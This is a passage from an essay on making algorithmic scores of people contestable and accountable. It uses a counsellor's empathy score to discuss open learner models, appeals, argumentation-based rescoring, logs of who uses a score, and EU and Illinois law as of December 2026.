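*Designing Contestability* (Hirsch and colleagues, 2017), a paper on machine learning in mental health, brought this problem to designers. *Contestability* is a system's capacity to let people challenge an output with evidence and have the challenge acted on. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the argument that models will go on making mistakes, which can harm both the people judged and those responsible for the system, so people should be able to intervene before a prediction takes effect.

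Alfrink and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and used them to build a framework of five features that a system should have. The right-hand column applies each feature to the clinic.

| Feature | What it could mean for the counsellor |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second model scores each session, and a person checks those on which the two disagree |
| Interactive control over decisions | Her supervisor can override a score or add context to it |
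| Explanations | She learns how the score came about, and why the clinic thinks this is a good way to judge her |
| Human review and intervention requests | She can ask a person to reconsider, and gets a reply to her arguments |
| Tools for scrutiny | Her professional association can examine the error rates and how the company built the software |

The framework's six practices cover the whole life of a system. Before building a system, developers should assess possible harms and make contestability a condition for accepting it. They should continually debate with the people affected what the data and the model should represent, which Alfrink and colleagues call an *agonistic* approach. They should check quality during development and again after release, using corrections and appeals as evidence. They should teach users the system's limits, and outside bodies should oversee the whole process.

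The counsellor can use most of the features only after she has a score, when the indicators are already fixed. The agonistic approach lets her object to an indicator, or to scoring empathy at all, while a change still takes little work.

The framework collects proposals, and many of the papers behind it don't rest on tested designs. Alfrink and colleagues left testing their own framework to later work. They are also cautious about human review, its most familiar element. A reviewer adds little if she sees only what the software saw or lacks the authority to change the result. She may also be biased and do worse than the software, so they recommend comparing the two.

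### Students who argue with their learner model

Educational software has let people dispute its judgements since the 1990s. A tutoring program usually keeps a *learner model*, an estimate of what a student knows, which it infers from her answers and uses to choose her next exercise. *Open learner models* show her that estimate, and some also let her edit it or negotiate over it.

Bull and Pain's Mr Collins (1995), a system for language learners, was an early example of negotiation between user and system. For each type of sentence, it stored and displayed two ratings: the system's estimate of the student's knowledge and the student's confidence in that knowledge. Either the student or the system could challenge a rating, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or propose a compromise. The student did so by choosing menu entries such as "I have forgotten" and "I have read".

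Later systems used similar moves but differed in how they treated a dispute that discussion couldn't settle.

| System | Whose view prevails |
|---|---|
| Mr Collins | Neither: it keeps both ratings |
| xOLM | The student's |
| EER-Tutor | The system's, after the student has answered further questions |
| EI-OSM | The teacher's |

Nine students in a study of Mr Collins challenged the system's model when they disagreed with it, and most liked it when the system challenged their changes in return. The 11 participants in the evaluation of EER-Tutor also liked the discussion. Bull acknowledges that most such studies are quite limited. Students' approval also doesn't establish that the disputed estimates became more accurate.

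Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, compared seeing an estimate with negotiating over it. Twenty-five children aged 10 and 11 used software that estimated their knowledge of six science topics on a scale from 0 to 1 and displayed it as smiley faces. The children also rated themselves. After each question, the software updated its estimate *y*:

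new *y* = (1 − α) × old *y* + α*x*

Here *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the latest answer counts. If α were 0.3, two right answers would raise an estimate of 0.2, which the software displays as "low", to 0.44 and then to 0.61, which it displays as "good". A child who disputed an estimate could therefore change it by answering more questions. In one published exchange, a child disputed a "low" rating on evaporation, got two questions right and reached "good".

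About half the children could only look at the two sets of ratings. The others could also discuss them with a chatbot, which explained the estimates and raised disagreements itself. At the start, the total gap between a child's ratings and the software's across the six topics averaged 1.74. It shrank by 0.45 among children who could only look and by 1.35 among those with the chatbot. Extra practice can't explain the difference, because the children with the chatbot answered fewer questions (35 on average, against 51).

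Kerly and Bull treat a smaller gap between the children's ratings and the software's as more accurate self-assessment, but that holds only if the software's estimates were right. The chatbot pressed children to resolve each difference, and the first option it offered was to change their rating to match the software's. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because children deferred to the software. A separate test of the children's knowledge at the end would have shown whether their new ratings were more accurate.

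*Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model* tested what students do when the estimate is wrong and they have full control over it. Twenty engineering students answered questions on the programming language C and then saw six statements about what they believed, each with a five-point scale they could change. Britland had secretly reversed two of the statements. One said that the student had a misconception about something they in fact understood, and the other presented a misconception as knowledge.

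Fifteen students at least partly corrected the unflattering error, eight of them by moving the value to the other end of the scale, but nobody corrected the flattering one. Fifteen students also left their learner models looking stronger than their answers justified.

Some of this may be innocent. A student who reads a correct statement about C may recognise it as true and sincerely agree that she believes it, even though she has just answered as if she didn't. The screen also had buttons for short explanations of each topic, so some students may have learned the right answer before they edited. Nothing depended on the result, so students had little reason to cheat. But a clinic should expect the same pattern from counsellors who correct their own transcripts, and counsellors would have much more to gain. Tanimoto, in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, warns that a learner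 may be tempted to hack into an unflattering model to "fix" it.

### Seeing the reasoning and changing it

In *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared letting users see how a system interpreted their request with also letting them change that interpretation. The participants were 180 adult musicians, from beginners to professionals, and the system composed music rather than scoring people. Each musician used three versions, all running on GPT-4o, for two weeks each, in varying order. The basic version took a written request and returned music. The transparent version also displayed the steps it had used to interpret the request. The third let people delete or rewrite those steps, and warned them when the music was drifting back towards common conventions.

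A songwriter asked for a rhythm in 7/8 time and kept getting 4/4. In the transparent version, he could read the step that turned irregular rhythms into 4/4, but he "had no way to stop it". In the editable version, he replaced that step with an instruction to keep the 7/8 pulse, and the next piece kept it. But when a musician told the software to retain the open fifths of Cantonese opera, the next version kept them only partly.

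In questionnaires, people rated the editable version highest for contestability and the basic one lowest. This ranking is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. One item was about whether "my disputes visibly influenced subsequent reasoning or outputs", and users of the transparent version could not dispute anything, so their low ratings were almost guaranteed. Hu and colleagues show the averages only in a chart, without statistical tests. The editable version also differed from the transparent one in other ways besides editing.

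The songwriter's experience still shows that an explanation can help someone find a fault but leave them unable to fix it. But he was the only judge of whether the music was what he wanted. If a counsellor could delete the step "four pieces of advice, so lower the score", she would get a better score whether or not she deserved it. For scores, people need to be able to dispute a step, and somebody else has to be able to refuse the change.

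### Appeals to another person

An appeal gives the decision to another person. Research on appeals has mostly studied whether people find the process fair. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites an experiment in which a group had to divide something among its members. People considered the outcome fairer if they could correct or appeal it. The paper also cites findings that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. Social media users who had challenged the removal of their posts complained of unclear instructions, getting no reply and never reaching a human.

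An appeal may also make no difference to how people see a decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, ran a large online experiment on appeals against automated content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs they tested made people consider the decisions fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Reconsidering one decision can't resolve these broader objections, which may partly explain why the appeals had so little effect.

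Members of a small group can also see what their corrections change, whereas users of a huge platform may expect nothing to happen. A counselling clinic is more like the small group, so it has a better chance of convincing users that an appeal can make a difference, whether or not the law requires it to offer appeals.

None of these findings shows whether appeals make decisions more accurate. A clinic could test this by having an independent rater listen to the disputed passages and label them without knowing the software's label or the counsellor's, then counting how often the rater's label matched each.

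### Computing a revised score

Correcting a transcript does not change the rule used to score it. If a user challenges the rule, someone has to work out how to change it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for systems that represent a judgement as a network of arguments. In its example, a film's rating depends on arguments about its acting, writing and themes. Each argument has a strength from 0 to 1, and each link has a weight that determines how much one argument supports or attacks another. The user states the result she wants, and the algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network produces it.

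A small invented case shows the calculation. The claim is "this session was empathic", with a starting strength of 0.5. Reflections support it with strength 0.6 and weight 0.5, and unrequested advice attacks it with strength 0.8 and weight 1. Under one of the standard rules, when the attack outweighs the support, the claim's final strength is

0.5 × (1 + support − attack) = 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1) = 0.25

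The counsellor argues that telling a drunk man not to drive shouldn't count so heavily, and that a result of 0.5 would be fair. To decide which weight to adjust, the method calculates how much each one affects the result. Lowering the weight of advice by 0.1 would add 0.04, slightly more than the 0.03 from raising the weight of reflections by the same amount. Cutting the weight of advice from 1 to 0.375 makes the attack equal to the support (0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3), and the result becomes 0.5.

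From this, the clinic can see what it would have to believe about advice to accept her score. That is useful in an argument, but the clinic still has to decide whether to believe it. If the clinic kept the new weight for everyone, a colleague who had lectured a sober client would also get a better score. The clinic should therefore either rescore a set of old sessions with the new weight before adopting it, or make an exception for this session and leave the rule unchanged.

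Yin and colleagues suggest that the weights in film recommendations could reflect each user's preferences, which is reasonable because a viewer can decide for herself how much acting matters. But a counsellor who chose the weights used to assess her would be setting her own grade. Yin and colleagues tested whether their algorithm reaches the requested result in artificial networks, but they didn't test it on real disputes.

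Designers can also use corrections to retrain a model, which Alfrink and colleagues include among the uses of feedback after release. But if counsellors report only the errors that hurt them, as Britland's students did, retraining will make the model's scores too lenient. The training data should include randomly chosen lines that a rater has checked for errors that help counsellors as well as errors that hurt them.

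### Effort, self-interest and mistakes

Contesting a score takes time, and the person who may have been scored wrongly has to spend it. If a session has 840 statements and checking each takes ten seconds, a full check takes 140 minutes, longer than most sessions. The software can shorten this by listing the labels that could change the result. In the session with 14 reflections and 20 questions, the counsellor could reach "medium" by overturning two of the four advice labels, or "high" by showing that three of the questions were reflections, which would give her 17 of each. She would then have to check only the 20 questions and four advice labels, 24 lines instead of 840. The same list would show a dishonest counsellor which labels to dispute, which is another reason to check some lines that helped her.

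Even a short process favours people with time and confidence. Novice counsellors, who tended to accept CORE-MI's scores, would probably file few challenges, and a clinic that took their silence as agreement would overestimate the software's accuracy. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting representatives act for individuals, publishing past appeals so that people can compare their treatment with others', and allowing groups to challenge a system together. If twelve counsellors with the same accent find the same transcription error, one joint complaint could lead the company to fix it for all twelve.

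People may also settle a disagreement without using the system. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI recommendations and listed 60 actions they might take in response. Some were clicks on the screen, but others were conversations, such as ringing a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. For a counsellor, talking to her supervisor may be quicker and more useful than filling in a form. But if nobody records the conversation, the score stays in the system, and the next person with the same problem has to start again.

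Some challenges will be self-serving, and others sincere but wrong. More than half of Britland's students rated their ability in C higher than their answers showed. Designers can guard against both kinds of challenge by asking for evidence beyond the user's own word, as EER-Tutor does by asking further questions. A counsellor can cite the recording when a word is disputed, but can't use it to prove that a remark was empathic.

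For such disputes, a clinic could do what Mr Collins did and keep both the software's 3 and the counsellor's 5, along with her reason for the 5. Her supervisor would then see the disagreement instead of only the 3, and could listen to the session before deciding. If the clinic averaged the two scores into a 4, it would lose this information, and counsellors would soon learn to claim a 7 to bring the average up to 5.

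## Who answers for a measure when other people use it

A note of the counsellor's disagreement helps her only if the people who use her score read it, and she may not know who they are. A score made for supervision can also reach a clinic's manager or the insurer that pays for the sessions. Bellotti and Edwards's third principle, disclosing who is acting and what they are doing, applies here. They phrased it as questions about anyone else in the system: "Who is that, what are they doing and what have they done?"

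Bellotti and Edwards found in their research on how people manage personal information that many were uncomfortable about sharing the notes they took at meetings. Bellotti and Edwards thought such people might want to decide who could see their notes, and to know how often a particular person viewed or copied them. The same concern is stronger with a score, because the person it describes didn't write it and may never have seen it.

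### What a perfect explanation leaves out

Suppose a clinic scores every counselling session for empathy from 1 to 7. In April, one counsellor gets two new clients instead of her usual six. She asks about her scores, and the clinic shows her the definition, the indicators, the passages that counted and the model version. She finds no mistakes and accepts that her average for the last 30 sessions was 3.4.

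She still doesn't know why she has fewer clients. The explanation covers every step from the recording to the score of 3.4, but not the later decision about her clients. A log of who used the score would cover that decision.

| Date | Who | What they opened | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Her supervisor | One session and its recording | Monthly supervision | A conversation with her on 5 March |
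| 1 April | The clinic's manager | Averages for all 40 counsellors | Assigning new clients | Counsellors below 3.5 got two clients each |
| 2 April | The booking program | Her average | Offering appointments | It stopped offering her evening slots |
| 9 April | The insurer's quality team | A list of counsellors below 3.5 | Contract review | Not known |

The manager's entry shows a threshold of 3.5, which the counsellor missed by 0.1. No explanation of the model could have shown this, because the threshold isn't part of the model. She can now question the threshold without disputing any of her scores. If single scores are typically off by 1 point and the errors are unrelated, an average of 30 sessions is typically off by 1/√30, or about 0.18. In that case, the clinic cut her caseload over a difference smaller than the typical error.

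The log includes a program because Bellotti and Edwards wanted people to know which systems, as well as which people, could get at their information. They were concerned about the records a system builds up over time and might pass to applications the person has never heard of. They thought users might need to know how long the system keeps these records.

The insurer's entry is incomplete because the clinic's software can't record what another company does with a list. Bellotti and Edwards advised designers to fix a component that doesn't supply such details, or else tell users what it can't supply. The clinic could require the insurer by contract to report any decision it bases on the list. Until then, a counsellor who sees "not known" at least knows whom to ask.

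Disclosure can also influence the people who open the score. Bellotti and Edwards wanted users to notice when information they came across belonged to somebody else and might not be public, even if the system let them open it. Before the manager opens the averages, the screen could show a notice that the clinic collected them for supervision and that counsellors will see who looked. He might then question whether he should use the averages to assign clients.

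However, if a supervisor glances at a 3 and then marks the session down, the score has anchored her judgement, but the log shows only that she opened it. The log also misses scores that people pass on in conversation. Notifying counsellors of every viewing could upset them as much as the sounds of strangers opening their folders upset people at Apple. The clinic could let counsellors check the log when they like, and alert them only when someone uses a score to make a decision.

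### How people react to being scored for others

People's objections to a measure often depend on who will use it. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American adults for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020). Some were uncomfortable because of what a company might do with the results, while others disliked emotion recognition whatever its purpose. Participants expected to post less, write more vaguely or leave the platform. These were only predictions, and several participants already had privacy concerns, so we can't tell from the interviews how many people would do these things.

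Andalibi and Buss also cite a British survey in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition. Another 30.6% were comfortable with it if the data were anonymous and not linked to them, but only 8.2% were comfortable if the results were linked to them. At work, the measure is usually meant to link a score to a person.

Lakhiwal and colleagues found that explaining beforehand how software judges people can reduce stress and deception among job applicants. This leaves open how a counsellor would react to learning that an insurer had read her average. It might well make her more anxious, but she would have reason to be, and she could act on the information.

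### The chain of answerability

The company that makes a decision may not be the one that computed the score behind it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the logic of its assessment, and another court then had to ask the EU's judges what a proper explanation would contain.

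The counsellor's score passes through a similar chain.

| Who | What they can know and explain | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the indicators, the known errors and the current version | What the clinic does with a score |
| Clinic | Why it bought the measure, who has access and what thresholds it set | Why the model gave a particular session a 3 |
| Supervisor | What she decided and what else she considered | How far the score swayed her |
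| Counsellor | What happened in the session and what she meant | Who read her score and how they used it |

A developer that rents its language model from another company may not be able to explain a change in the scores either.

It can be unclear who is responsible for a measure even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose the counsellor asks her supervisor why she has fewer clients. The supervisor refers her to the manager who assigns them, and the manager says assignments follow the scores. The developer says its scores are advisory and each clinic chooses its own thresholds. All of this is true, but nobody has explained why the threshold is 3.5. Abiri (2026) calls this "governance by no one" in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, and expects it wherever a system lacks justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration.

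Abiri separates two causes of opacity. Some models are too complex for people to follow, and some companies keep how their models work secret. A developer can end the secrecy by publishing the model, but that doesn't make it simpler. The clinic's threshold is hidden because the manager never told the counsellors about it, although it is one number that he could explain in a sentence.

The clinic is best placed to keep the counsellor from being passed from one party to the next, since it employs her and has contracts with both the developer and the insurer. It could name one person who must get her an answer, even when somebody else has the information. The manager would still have to justify the threshold, and the developer would still have to supply the version and error rates.

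Putting a supervisor between the score and the decision doesn't guarantee much by itself. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, summarise four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective human oversight:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can change the score or stop the decision.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a mistake.
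- **Self-control:** she is in charge of what she is doing, which is doubtful if she is exhausted after forty sessions.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly, and her clinic doesn't reward her for agreeing with the software.

If any of the four is missing, the clinic has someone to blame but no real check on the software. Viberg and colleagues add that designing a system to make them possible may not be enough, because people also need help developing the competence and motivation to act against "the path of least resistance".

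### Accountable to whom?

*Learning analytics* is the use of data about students to understand and support their learning. In his talk *Algorithmic Accountability for Learning Analytics*, Buckingham Shum (2016) asked what it would mean for a learning analytics tool to be accountable, and to whom. He suggested that, from a human-centred point of view, "algorithmic accountability may be the wrong focus".

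AWA, the essay software he helped to study, shows why the doubt is reasonable. A student can learn exactly which words triggered a highlight, but she also needs to know whether acting on the highlights will improve her essay. Her lecturer needs to know how the highlights relate to the marking criteria, and the university has to decide whether the software is worth students' time. Even a clear explanation of the algorithm would not answer these questions.

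The algorithm still matters when it changes. If a new version of a language model grades more harshly, as in Sunkavalli's experiment, even a teacher with good judgement and a fair marking policy can't explain a student's lower score without knowing about the update. Buckingham Shum's doubt therefore applies better to a stable tool with readable rules than to an opaque grader that its supplier keeps updating.

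*Stakeholder Responsibility for Building Trustworthy Learning Analytics in the AI-Era* (Svetec, Divjak and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility among educational leaders, teachers and students. Leaders decide which data to collect and pay for training and support. Teachers make sure that the analytics fit the course, and interpret the results with each student's needs in mind. Students say what would help them and decide how to use the feedback. The proposal is based on the authors' own views and on discussions with experts and educators, and has not been tested. It also leaves open who should take responsibility when generative AI draws conclusions about people.

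Svetec and colleagues report that more than ten years of research at the Open University, a British university that uses analytics dashboards on a large scale, suggests that fewer than half of teachers use them regularly. Some want more training, and some doubt the data or don't know what to do about a warning. A student might reasonably assume that someone will contact her if the software marks her as likely to fail. If nobody opens the dashboard, she gets no help, even though no teacher has made a bad decision about her. A log that recorded unread warnings as well as views would show that nobody had acted. The university's leaders would have to answer for that inaction if they had given teachers neither the time nor the training to respond.

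Students also can't take their share of responsibility if they don't know what others see about them. Svetec and colleagues want each university to tell its students what data it collects about them, for what purpose, and how it will analyse the data and use the results. A student who sees only a friendly reminder to log in more often can't ask about the weekly risk score her tutor receives, because she doesn't know it exists.

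### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws give people a right to some of this information. The table covers the EU's privacy law (the GDPR), its AI Act, its directive on platform workers (people who get jobs through an app), and an Illinois law.

| Law | What the person can learn | From whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | The procedure applied and the data used | The organisation responsible for the processing | In force |
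| GDPR, access to data | Who received the data | The same | In force |
| AI Act, emotion recognition outside the ban | That such a system is operating | The organisation using it | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using it | Applicable on paper, but its scope is unclear |
| Platform Work Directive | What the platform monitors, why, and who receives the data | The platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
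| Illinois video interview law | That AI will analyse the interview, and how it works | The employer | In force since 2020 |

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of what the GDPR requires when it ruled on the Austrian case. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which answers a What If question. They also held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Companies that rely on language models could struggle to describe what was "actually applied". If a model's written reason doesn't match how it reached the score, passing that reason on probably doesn't satisfy the ruling.

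This right concerns decisions that software makes without a person. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that computing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score. The counsellor might therefore have the right if her manager simply applies the threshold, but might not if he listens to her sessions and makes up his own mind. She would have to find out what he did to know whether she had the right.

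The GDPR gives people some of the information that a log of uses would. The counsellor could normally find out that the insurer had received her data, but she would have less right to know which colleagues had looked at it. In another 2023 case, a man who was both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked which staff had looked at his records. The Court ruled that he could learn when and why they had looked, but normally not their names, unless he needed them to exercise his own rights. It also took the staff's rights into account. Bellotti and Edwards's principle is stricter, since they wanted people to be visible to those their actions affect.

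EU lawmakers went further than disclosure for AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, has banned these systems since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, gives an example of a banned use: a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. The guidelines do not extend the ban to software that infers emotions from written text, or to a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

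Under this reading, an employer could run something like the E-meter on its employees' emails, though other laws might prevent it. The empathy measures are harder to classify. Xiao and colleagues' system scores words, but CORE-MI also analyses the counsellor's voice. A regulator would also have to decide whether empathy is an emotion or a skill. The ban depends on the type of data, but the counsellor's objection to having her feelings scored would be much the same whether the system used a transcript or a recording.

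Where emotion recognition remains legal, people must at least be told that it is in use. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the transparency duties for products that score users' emotions have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the law classes the product as high-risk. The call centre's customers would have to be told that the system was operating, but this duty alone doesn't entitle them to their scores.

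Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to what the counsellor needs. It lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions people make based on a score, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The clinic would have to explain how it used the 3.4, and probably the threshold, but wouldn't have to list everyone who had seen the score. BEUC, a European consumer group that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must also let people challenge the decision effectively.

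It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules for classifying systems used in work and education until 2 December 2027. A court could hold that the Act's existing list of high-risk uses is enough to apply Article 86 now, or that no such system counts as high-risk until the rules take effect.

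Under the amendments, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that installs its empathy measure in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design may never have to follow the rules.

Enforcement and training requirements have weakened in the meantime. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that supervise certain systems. It also reports that organisations originally had to ensure, as best they could, that people operating AI understood it sufficiently, but now only have to support the development of that understanding. This lowers the standard for a supervisor who must recognise when a score is wrong, which is when the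 counsellor most depends on her.

Platform workers get more specific protection. A platform must tell them the main factors behind its automated decisions, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. The directive also forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state and, unlike the AI Act, makes no exception for written text. A counsellor who finds clients through an app might have better protection than one on a clinic's payroll, depending on how her country has put the directive into law.

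The Illinois law mainly regulates what happens before an applicant is scored. An employer that wants AI to analyse video interviews must tell applicants which general types of characteristics the AI evaluates and get their consent. The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to assess the applicant. The law gives rejected applicants no right to see their scores or learn what part the scores played in the decision.

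### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Developers object, legitimately, that explanations could give away their trade secrets. A rival that collected enough What If answers could start to reconstruct a model. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company can't settle the matter by itself, but must give the information it considers secret to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. The counsellor may still never see the disputed material, but someone independent of the developer will have checked the claim that it is secret. The objection doesn't apply to most of the log, because the name of the insurer and the clinic's threshold aren't the developer's secrets.

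The worry about gaming is also weaker here than it was for indicators. Learning that the manager has read her average doesn't help a counsellor raise it. Learning about the threshold might, if she can choose which sessions to submit and sends only the easy ones. The clinic could prevent that by selecting sessions at random. If supervisors know that counsellors can see what they open, some may also avoid listening to a recording for fear of seeming distrustful. The counsellor would then be worse off, because her supervisor would have read only the score.

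A stronger objection, especially for a small clinic, is that explaining and reviewing scores takes too much staff time. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and proposes published rules, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to request a review. If 40 counsellors each hold 200 sessions a year and challenge 2% of the 8,000 scores, the 160 reviews would take 120 hours at 45 minutes each. Many clinics could spare that time, but if the measure saves supervisors only 100 hours a year, the reviews would take more time than it saves.

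Abiri expects such procedures to make people more willing to accept a system's authority, and cites research showing that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons and a fair process. But in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment with appeals against content moderation, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer. So a clinic that pays for reviews to win its counsellors' approval may be disappointed. It has a better reason to pay for them if they uncover wrong scores and bad thresholds.

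The log takes less work because software can record automatically who opened a score and when, but someone has to enter the reason. Stating a purpose for each of 8,000 viewings a year, at 15 seconds each, would take supervisors about 33 hours, and many would soon type "review" every time. The clinic could require a stated purpose only for viewings that lead to a change in someone's clients, pay or training, and have the person who made the change sign the entry.
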